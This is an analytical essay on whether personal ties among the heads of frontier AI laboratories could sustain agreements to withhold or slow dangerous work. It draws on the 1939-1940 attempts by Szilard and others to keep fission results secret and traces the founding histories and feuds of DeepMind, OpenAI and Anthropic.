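# Personal ties among the leaders of frontier AI laboratories and their power to restrain dangerous work

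## The question and the people it concerns

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Only a handful of Western companies do this, and the people who founded and run them mostly know one another. Many worked together before becoming competitors, and some have since financed, hired or sued each other. Several say openly that their products could escape human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over an AI that improves itself without constraint, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026).

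Could a few dozen people who know one another hold back a dangerous technology by agreement while their companies compete to build and sell it? Holding back, or withholding, means choosing not to publish a result, not to release a model, or to develop a capability more slowly than one could. A restraint network is a set of people whose personal ties help them agree to withhold and keep to that agreement. The ties may come from shared work, study, friendship, kinship or investment, and may be hostile as well as friendly.

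Physicists tried something similar with nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, and at least one of today's leaders has that attempt in mind. *How to think about the AI gods* (VandeHei, 2026), a short account of the leaders based on the journalist Kevin Roose's work, names Leo Szilard as the hero of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Szilard urged his fellow physicists to keep the chain reaction secret. Amodei used to give every new employee a history of the atomic bomb.

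Amodei has also made the boldest claim about what a personal tie could do. In January 2026 he shared a stage in Davos with Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and the World Economic Forum published the transcript. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Amodei, who thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years, wished for Hassabis's longer timeline of five to ten. The moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. But if the United States stopped selling them advanced chips, he said, the contest would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out". His answer leaves out at least three other American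 competitors.

### Laboratories and leaders in December 2026

| Laboratory | Main models | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT, ChatGPT | Sam Altman, co-founder and chief executive; Greg Brockman, co-founder and president |
| Google DeepMind, a unit of Alphabet | Gemini | Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair, also Alphabet's chief scientist; Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president |
| Anthropic | Claude | Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive |
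| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Grok | Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Muse | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive; Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer |

Some of these titles are only months old. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until August 2026, when Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Kavukcuoglu did not take the title of chief executive and reports to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive. At OpenAI, Altman appeared as chief executive at an Amazon conference at the start of December (Moore, *The rate of change has really been astonishing*, 2026). But *OpenAI Consolidates under Brockman, pre-IPO* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge, says that Brockman runs the company from day to day.

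Musk still leads the laboratory that many people call xAI, but its name has changed. It merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and became SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI because President Trump wanted people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

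Veterans of the big laboratories started or shaped many of the younger or smaller efforts around these five companies. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, and Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Shane Legg, joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead a new AI division. The latest such departure came in August 2026, when Jeff Dean left Google after 27 years to co-found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan reports that three other former Google researchers joined Dean and that Alphabet is a founding investor, so the new company starts with a tie to the old one. The Chinese laboratories, including Liang Wenfeng's DeepSeek, are largely outside this network.

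### Results, models and pace

A laboratory can withhold a finding or method that would help others build the same kind of system. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave test scores but left out the model's size, the hardware, the training data and the training method.

A laboratory can also finish a model and keep it from the public. Wang says that Meta did this in 2026, when it delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, and offers the delay as evidence that an uncontrolled rush to superintelligence is not inevitable and that leaders' choices matter. But a late release alone is weak evidence of restraint. Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was also well behind its target date in the summer of 2026, and Nolan counts the delay among the company's difficulties.

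Finally, a company can limit its speed. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The heads of four rival laboratories endorsed it on 12 September 2026, as Berkowitz described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). One way to pace is to ration computing power. Zuckerberg has called for most of it to go toward serving customers rather than toward AI that improves itself. His company plans to spend at least $135 billion on capital investment in a year, mostly because of AI, and serving customers would also be a sensible way to earn some of that money back.

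A laboratory can adopt one of these forms of restraint without the others. A company that keeps a model off the market can still use it internally, and the internal use may matter more. Amodei explained at Davos that models that are good at coding and AI research help to produce the next generation of models, which then speeds up the one after that. Some Anthropic engineers had already told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. So a laboratory could withhold every release and still speed up its development. It might even pull further ahead, because its competitors would have no public product to study.

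They also differ in how easily a company can reverse them. Nobody can recall a published method, or a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) are on thousands of private computers. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't undo what users have already done with it. Pace is the easiest to adjust in either direction, so a promise to slow down is easy to make and to abandon.

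### Alone or by agreement

A laboratory that acts alone has the advantage of needing nobody's consent. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use the full version to produce deceptive writing at scale. That August two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained and released a model of the same size as the full version. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay allowed some months for study, but it could not stop others with the skill and a modest budget from building a similar model.

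Any decision a laboratory makes alone about its pace has the same weakness. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports a September 2026 interview in which Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. If OpenAI kept strictly to that, it alone would lose customers and staff, while the public would gain only as much safety as the other laboratories allowed. An agreement would spread the losses, since a company that slows down with its rivals keeps its place among them. But it would also tempt each company to carry on secretly, because one that did so while the others waited could gain the most.

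Parallel conduct, in which rivals act alike without agreeing to, lies between the two. One laboratory delays a model, and a second sees this and delays its own, without the two meeting or promising anything. Either laboratory can end this restraint at any time without consulting the other.

### For safety or for profit

Most company secrets have nothing to do with danger. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models as reasons for withholding details. Both reasons may well have been sincere, but readers could not tell how much of the omission each one accounted for.

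The difference matters because a firm with a valuable method will guard it for profit without any encouragement from friends at other firms, so a restraint network deserves no credit for that secrecy. The better test of restraint for safety is whether a company sacrifices a commercial advantage, for example by giving up revenue from a finished model, or by telling its competitors about a danger it has found when silence would leave them exposed. The test is imperfect because a company may also delay a product to avoid a lawsuit or a hostile law. Berkowitz suggests a motive of that kind for the September statements, since putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms.

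When several rival companies slow down together, each may also spend less on computing power and worry less about being overtaken. A pact sincerely intended to improve safety can therefore benefit every member commercially, and companies can also present a pact they made for business reasons as a safety measure.

### What a restraint network needs

For a group of competitors to withhold something by agreement and keep withholding it, six conditions have to hold, at least roughly.

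- Contact: members must be able to reach one another privately and early, before a paper is in print or a model on sale. Amodei said at Davos that he had talked with Hassabis many times about the risks of AI. Researchers who change employers add links lower down; Luke Metz, whose latest move Fried reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026), went from OpenAI to Thinking Machines, back to OpenAI and then to Meta.

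- Trust: each member must expect the others to keep a promise even when breaking it would pay. Knowing someone well can just as easily destroy this expectation. VandeHei writes that Amodei deeply distrusts Altman, a former colleague at OpenAI.

- A way to notice and punish defection: to defect is to break a promise of restraint while others keep it. The other members have to find out before the defector has gained much, and then do something that hurts. A forbidden publication gives itself away, but a training run inside a guarded data center may not. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a laboratory. The day after the September statements, Berkowitz still thought it an open question whether the four leaders agreed on what such evaluators would be, or on what "slow" meant.

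- Members who control the work: a promise is worth little if the person who gives it cannot stop the research. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and probably can. Hassabis's position is less clear since August, because the person who now oversees Gemini answers to Pichai.

- Coverage of everyone able to do it: one capable outsider can undo the restraint of all the members, and may profit from the time they give up. The number of outsiders also grows as methods spread and experienced people leave to start companies.

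- Legal permission: competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, and a good motive does not by itself excuse one. Parallel conduct is on safer ground, which leaves companies freer to imitate one another's caution than to promise it.

Some of these can substitute for others. People who trust each other deeply can cooperate for a while despite poor monitoring, and good monitoring lets people cooperate even if they cannot stand each other, which is roughly how arms inspections work. Coverage is different, because goodwill among the members will not slow down somebody who never joined. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could settle matters depended on the American government first using its control over chip exports to hold back everyone in China who might otherwise catch up.

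## How physicists tried to withhold fission results in 1939 and 1940

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split the uranium nucleus. A splitting nucleus releases energy, and if it also releases neutrons that split other nuclei, the process can multiply into a chain reaction. Some neutrons always escape or get absorbed by other atoms, so a chain reaction was possible only if each fission released well over one neutron on average.

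The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been looking for a way to produce a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. In 1935, the historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Britain's leading physicists were unenthusiastic. They disliked scientific secrecy and thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. Szilard had also patented his ideas to control their use, and he got the British government to keep the patent secret, but some colleagues suspected him of wanting money.

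### The request of 1939

By January 1939 Szilard was in New York without a job, and he thought fission might make a chain reaction possible. He wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes going with Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to ask Fermi why. Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him, he estimated the chance at 10 percent. Rabi replied that 10 percent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he took it to mean assuming that it would happen.

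On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, or Joliot, in Paris. They already knew of each other's work. In a November 1937 letter, Joliot had offered Szilard the use of a high-voltage machine for an experiment. Szilard now explained that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that some physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep the subject out of the journals. They had not yet decided, and he would cable if they did. The letter therefore contained no request for Joliot to accept or refuse. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own uranium work and supposed that every nuclear laboratory was doing the same, but did not bring up secrecy. Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were pursuing the experiment that mattered, though each believed it had many competitors.

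No cable came, so Joliot and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of withholding results. They reported in the 18 March issue of *Nature* that fission released neutrons. Two teams at Columbia, one with Szilard and one with Fermi, had found the same thing. The Columbia teams estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia.

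Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi found secrecy repellent, but he said that this was a democracy and he would go with the majority. He arranged for the journal to wait. Then they heard about the French paper, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons. He thought Joliot might agree to secrecy if Columbia stayed silent, because its physicists would read Joliot's results while he saw none of theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who hesitated.

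Szilard's friends used the delay to approach friends of their own. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, was close to Halban and cabled him a plan on 31 March. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that publication would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Weisskopf sent a similar cable to Patrick Blackett in Manchester, and Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian like Szilard, wrote to Paul Dirac asking him to support Blackett. Within days, Blackett and John Cockcroft backed the plan, and *Nature* and the Royal Society seemed likely to cooperate.

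In America, Merle Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Maurice Goldhaber in Illinois joined the plan, and so did John Tate, whose *Physical Review* received nearly all the country's important physics papers. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could make a devastating bomb and that anyone could keep it from the military. He still drafted a letter telling his institute to check with him before publishing. Within about a week, a few refugees with no official backing had won the cooperation of most of the people they needed outside Paris.

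### Joliot's refusal

Joliot, Halban and Kowarski cabled on 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had reported in February on neutrons that Richard Roberts, a member of Tuve's group, had observed. Szilard replied that Roberts's neutrons were a harmless side effect that appeared some seconds after fission, and that Tuve's group had since promised to cooperate. In his last cable Joliot said only that he had studied the question and favored publishing now.

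Weart later gathered the reasons the team remembered. Joliot believed in open science. Like Fermi and Bohr, he thought a bomb was many years off, if it was possible at all, and he expected industrial reactors much sooner. Being first with the results would help the team raise money for reactor work. They could hardly believe that every rival would stay silent under an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, its only sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have made it more plausible. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. They had probably just read a Science Service release that wrongly described their discovery as confirming the one in Washington.

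Joliot himself gave fewer reasons. He wrote to Szilard on 19 April that he agreed with the principle of a pact, but that it had to include every laboratory able to take up the question. Others were already working on it, and newspapers in France and abroad had explained what fission might do. He said those were his only reasons. He didn't mention money or priority, but a competitor might well leave those out when writing to another, so the letter can't settle how much they mattered. The official American history of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), attributes the refusal to one letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Joliot's point about coverage was sound in any case, because fission had been discovered in Germany and nobody proposed including the Germans.

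Pegram decided that Columbia should publish. He did not know how much support the plan to withhold results had won, and he acted partly on a mistake. Rabi had found that Goldhaber in Illinois knew the Columbia results and concluded that the news was out, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence. The Columbia papers appeared on 15 April. A week later the French team published a paper that Szilard had tried to stop. It estimated between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and many physicists began to take a chain reaction seriously. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. The French paper also helped to start the German program that Szilard feared, by prompting Georg Joos to write to the education ministry and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to write to the War Office.

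### The second attempt

Szilard wrote to Joliot again in July to say he regretted the outcome. He thought the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still form a second line of defense when they did. After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The United States was neutral, and its journals kept publishing fission papers.

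Szilard began with his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a reactor made of uranium and carbon, and asked Tate not to print them yet. He also used the paper to put pressure on the government through Albert Einstein, who let the White House know that it would be published unless somebody stepped in. Szilard then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. But the government did not want to act as censor, and when its uranium committee met in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

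Fermi and Anderson had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactor they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, and they found that carbon absorbs very few. When Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram had changed his mind since 1939 and asked Fermi to withhold it, and Fermi did. German physicists made their own measurements later that year, got them wrong, and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it.

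Weart thinks Fermi might conceivably have changed the course of the war by publishing the figure. Maurer, in *Self-Governance in Science*, goes further, arguing that the German choice does much to explain why the Nazis never built a working reactor and that the American embargo came just in time. That argument depends heavily on one number, which German physicists would have had to believe over their own measurements.

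In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper he planned to publish. Turner had worked out that uranium-238, the common form of the metal, would turn by steps into a new element if neutrons struck it in a reactor, and he predicted that this element would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which offered the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner had not realized that. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. Then, on 15 June, the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley, who had made element 93, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in Turner's chain. McMillan and Abelson had not seen how their work on new elements related to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

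Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, working through the National Research Council, proposed a committee to control publication. Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940 and Weart to about the start of June. Breit had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and Wigner, both of whom he had first met in Berlin (*Gregory Breit*, interview by Weart, 1975). The resulting Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. Editors sent him doubtful papers, and he circulated them among the members by mail and told the editors the decision. Journals published the harmless papers, while only a limited number of researchers saw the rest. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit. Because of ill feeling toward Szilard, Breit left him out of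 the early consultations.

Participation was voluntary. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now in many respects "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks Breit's group controlled American publication on fission. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes a list of 18 withheld letters and articles that Tate drew up in March 1946. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues had presented their evidence for plutonium in two of them, from January and March 1941. Tate printed both in April 1946.

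### What the silence gave away

Breit's committee could keep results from foreign readers, but it could not hide their absence. The National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council announced the voluntary censorship, as TIME reported during the war, and so little open research remained that the *Physical Review* came out once a month instead of twice. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to recommend a Soviet bomb.

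Moscow had received warnings before Flerov's letter. *Bomb geographies*, by Högselius and Klüppelberg, traces the Kremlin's interest to intelligence reports about British and American work that arrived shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. In February 1941, Maslov's *Letter to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had already urged military work on atomic energy, citing research published mostly abroad. Soviet physicists could use Western publications to argue for a bomb project, and later could point to the halt in publication as further evidence.

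### Which conditions each attempt met

The six conditions for a restraint network fit the two attempts roughly like this:

| Condition | Spring 1939 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Good, but the definite plan reached Paris two weeks after the first French paper | Good, mostly by mail within one country |
| Trust | Strong among the émigrés and their friends, weak between Paris and Columbia | Less necessary, since reviewers saw doubtful papers before they went to print |
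| Noticing and punishing defection | Anyone could see a breach in print, but nobody carried out Szilard's idea of cutting Joliot off from American results | Editors could stop a paper in advance |
| Control of the work | Authors could hold back their own papers | Editors could hold them back too |
| Coverage | Paris refused; Germany and the Soviet Union were outside | Nearly complete in America; Britain was already silent; Germany and the Soviet Union were still outside |
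| Legal permission | No obstacle | No obstacle |

Friendship achieved more in 1939 than the common reading of the episode allows, which is that friendship failed that year and that war, the journals and a central committee succeeded in 1940. Personal approaches won over Blackett, Cockcroft, Goldhaber and Tuve's group within days. They failed in Paris, where the closest tie was Weisskopf's friendship with Halban, but the decision was Joliot's. Kowarski told Groueff (1964), in *Lew Kowarski's Interview*, that his own relation to Joliot was that of a dependent to a protector, and he suspected that inside the laboratory even he was closer to Joliot than Halban was. Fermi and Bohr, whose names would have carried more weight, did not write to Joliot in support of the plan. The physicists were also competing with one another. Weart described the nuclear physicists of the time to Kelly (2018), in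 *Spencer Weart's Interview*, as friendly rivals who gladly exchanged ideas and then went home to try to publish first.

Friendship also accounted for much of the secrecy in 1940. Before Breit's system was running, Szilard had persuaded Anderson and Turner not to publish, and Pegram had done the same with Fermi. The carbon figure and Turner's route to plutonium may have been the most valuable American secrets of that spring, and personal requests protected both. Breit came to the problem through his conversations with Szilard and Wigner. In Grace's (2014) *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian credited the failed campaign of 1939 with preparing physicists to think about weapons and with creating their first serious system of security review.

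Journal editors took part in both attempts, since Tate was already helping in 1939. That year an editor held a paper back when its authors asked him to, but under Breit's system he sent a doubtful paper to people who could judge its danger, whether or not the authors saw any. Such a review might have caught the letter on element 93. Relying on McMillan and Abelson to withhold it voluntarily could not have worked, because they did not know that they had anything to hide. Maurer adds that because editors were partly outside the research community, they could more easily take a stand when some of its members objected.

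War probably made the largest difference. It changed minds, as Lawrence's letter to Breit shows. It also meant that nobody had to persuade Joliot any longer, because French physicists had stopped publishing in September 1939 and Germany defeated France in June 1940. Breit therefore had to organize physicists in only one country. The war made that easier too, because so many American physicists moved into military research that, by Smyth's account, the committee soon had almost no papers to review.

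### What the physicists had to give up

The physicists had no shareholders, products on sale or competition law to worry about. Shareholders did come up once, in October 1939, when Szilard asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite, a form of carbon, for an experiment. Its research director, W. F. Barrett, said he was a gambling man himself but was not sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money. The company would have got the graphite back undamaged. A frontier laboratory that holds back a finished model asks its investors to risk far more.

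No one objected that it was anticompetitive for Breit and his colleagues to decide which of their rivals' papers could appear. Businesses had less freedom to make such arrangements. Maurer describes a guild of American dress manufacturers that refused to supply "unethical" retailers and held trials for those who broke its rules, until the Supreme Court struck the arrangement down.

The physicists did have to worry about credit. A young researcher who did not publish might not get a post, and Szilard suggested a fund to supplement the salaries of those who withheld their results. Dating the withheld papers to show who had finished first cost less and seems to have worked. Seaborg and McMillan waited five years for their plutonium letter to appear in print, but still shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A company that keeps a model off the market while a competitor sells one cannot recover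 the lost sales by proving that it finished first.

National rivalry made many physicists willing to keep quiet, because they feared Germany, but it made Joliot's team less willing, because they hoped to build a nuclear industry in France. One colleague's refusal was enough to end the first pact, and developers outside the circle of laboratory leaders, in China and elsewhere, could end an agreement among today's laboratories in the same way.

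But the physicists were withholding only papers, and none of them offered to slow the research. The 1939 plan would have let the cooperating laboratories keep reading one another's manuscripts. In November 1940, while the carbon figure was still unpublished, Columbia received a $40,000 government contract to continue work on the chain reaction.

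## How the founders of the AI laboratories are connected

Szilard and Joliot hardly knew each other when Szilard raised the idea of secrecy in 1939. Many founders of today's frontier laboratories have known one another for ten years or more, several as colleagues and a few as housemates. Many also entered the field because they thought advanced AI could be dangerous. Such people ought to find it easier than strangers to agree to go slowly. But more than once, people who shared this fear quarreled over who should build the technology, and some set up competing companies.

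### DeepMind and its first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything a human brain can. Hassabis and Legg had met as researchers at University College London, and Suleyman was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother. All three had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher known for warning about the dangers of AI.

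*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis, once the world's second-best chess player under 14, prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his venture fund invested £1.4 million in DeepMind and became its first major investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also worried about AI, invested in later rounds. Tallinn put the resulting stake at about 1 percent when correcting the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

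Hassabis met Elon Musk through the same circle, at a conference held around 2012 by Thiel's fund, which had also invested in SpaceX. Over lunch in the SpaceX cafeteria, Musk described colonizing Mars as an escape from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

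In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two graduate students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a neural network that recognized everyday objects with surprising accuracy. They then auctioned their services. DeepMind soon dropped out. Hinton and the students stopped the bidding at $44 million, while the Chinese company Baidu was still competing, and chose Google because they wanted to work there.

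The auction changed Hassabis's mind about independence, which he had considered the best protection against misuse of DeepMind's work. He and his co-founders looked for a buyer that would agree to bar military use and let an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Google accepted them and bought the company in January 2014, for $650 million by Metz and colleagues' account. Musk had also tried to buy it. According to an online *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. Musk may have helped prompt Google's offer by boasting to Google's co-founder Larry Page about the DeepMind investment.

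### OpenAI as an answer to Google

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity co-founded by Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others, held a private conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Musk, Sutskever and all three founders of DeepMind attended. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund some of it. The attendees could talk privately about a worry they shared, at a time when they had almost no products to protect.

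On 25 May Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By 24 June Musk had agreed to an outline in which five people, including him and Altman, would govern a new laboratory and decide how to use its technology for the good of the world.

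Metz and colleagues give more weight to an argument at Musk's birthday party that July. Page, a friend of Musk's for more than ten years, looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life. The two soon stopped speaking. *AI Valley* (Rivlin 2025) also dates the argument to the summer of 2015. If that date is right, the argument cannot have been the origin of OpenAI, because Musk had approved Altman's outline before the party. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument in 2013, in which case it could have contributed more to OpenAI's founding.

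On 14 August the ethics board that DeepMind's founders had demanded met for the first time, at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended. In December OpenAI opened as a nonprofit with Altman and Musk as co-chairs, Sutskever as research director and Hoffman among the donors. In a passage quoted in the *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed because Musk and Hoffman had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard. The emails support part of the complaint, since Musk had been discussing a rival laboratory for months when the board met. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had joined OpenAI, and proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

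Hassabis had hoped to gather the best researchers into a single team, like the Manhattan Project. According to VandeHei, he expected scientists and world leaders to govern the laboratory, which would show its work to the public only after solving the big problems. A single laboratory could have slowed down without needing its rivals to agree. The plan may never have been realistic, since Facebook and Baidu were already hiring researchers, but after OpenAI opened, slowing down would require an agreement between laboratories.

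The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where Musk and Hassabis sat on the same panel about superintelligence. Participants drew up 23 principles, which Musk, Hassabis and Sutskever endorsed. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate actively so that nobody cut corners on safety. The principles included no means of detecting or punishing a breach. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei and Legg, did cooperate on a paper about training AI systems from human judgments, published that June.

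Amodei, who had moved from Google to OpenAI in mid-2016, was interested in a more ambitious plan, which Keach Hagey and Berber Jin describe in a 2026 Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. In the fall of 2017, an adviser he had hired suggested to OpenAI's leaders that the nonprofit could coordinate the AI companies and eventually link them with the American government, as a step toward international coordination. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, thought OpenAI could use this to raise money by selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei thought that selling it to Russia and China would be close to treason, and considered resigning.

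### Musk's departure

According to a timeline published by OpenAI, its researchers had concluded by early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Donations were unlikely to cover that, so the founders discussed forming a company and quarreled over who would control it. That September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of Hassabis creating an "AGI dictatorship". They argued that, for the same reason, OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgment and asked why he cared so much about being chief executive.

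Late that year Musk tried to take control of OpenAI and combine it with Tesla. The others resisted, and in February 2018 Musk told the staff that he was leaving to work on AI at Tesla. Rivlin describes a panicky call that year in which Altman told Hoffman that the laboratory did not know how to reach its goal and that Musk was unhappy. OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. In a 2024 statement quoted by Fortune (2024), OpenAI's leaders complained that Musk had told them they would fail, "started a competitor" (xAI, founded in 2023) and then sued them.

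### The group that left to found Anthropic

Brockman got to know Dario Amodei at a shared house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco, where Amodei lived in early 2016 with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky ran a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good, and that took the dangers of AI seriously early on. Brockman knew Daniela from the payments company Stripe and often visited. He once argued there that AI's makers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that it was wise to broadcast the boldest forecasts, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Years later, Brockman thought the conversation showed a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

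Many of the quarrels inside OpenAI concerned power and credit. In 2017 Musk had Brockman and Sutskever list each employee's contributions, and between 10 and 20 percent of a staff of about 60 lost their jobs. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. After Musk left, Altman promised Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told those two they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Later, as research director, Amodei fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project. Amodei's sister, who co-led the project, offered to step down if Altman insisted on adding Brockman.

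In November 2019 Altman promoted Dario Amodei and promised him as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever received. A few months later Altman accused Dario and Daniela Amodei of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, and cited another executive as his source. Daniela called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. At the end of 2020 Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

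Amodei has left most of this out of his public explanations. In an interview published by Fortune (2023), he linked the departure to concerns about OpenAI and a wish to build a more trusted model. According to The Decoder, he has denied that technical disagreements were the reason and said that he had stopped believing the leaders were sincere. In 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point arguing with someone whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust, as Business Today (2026) reported. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei also disliked the commercial direction of the Microsoft deal, and that he and other researchers first asked the board to remove Altman and left only after that failed.

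OpenAI's announcement in December 2020 said the departing group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. It did not mention a quarrel. Brockman made his complaints inside the company, in a long review that accused Daniela Amodei of creating bureaucracy to get her way. Many employees saw the departure as a rebuke to Altman, according to a 2026 Reuters report in Daily Sabah.

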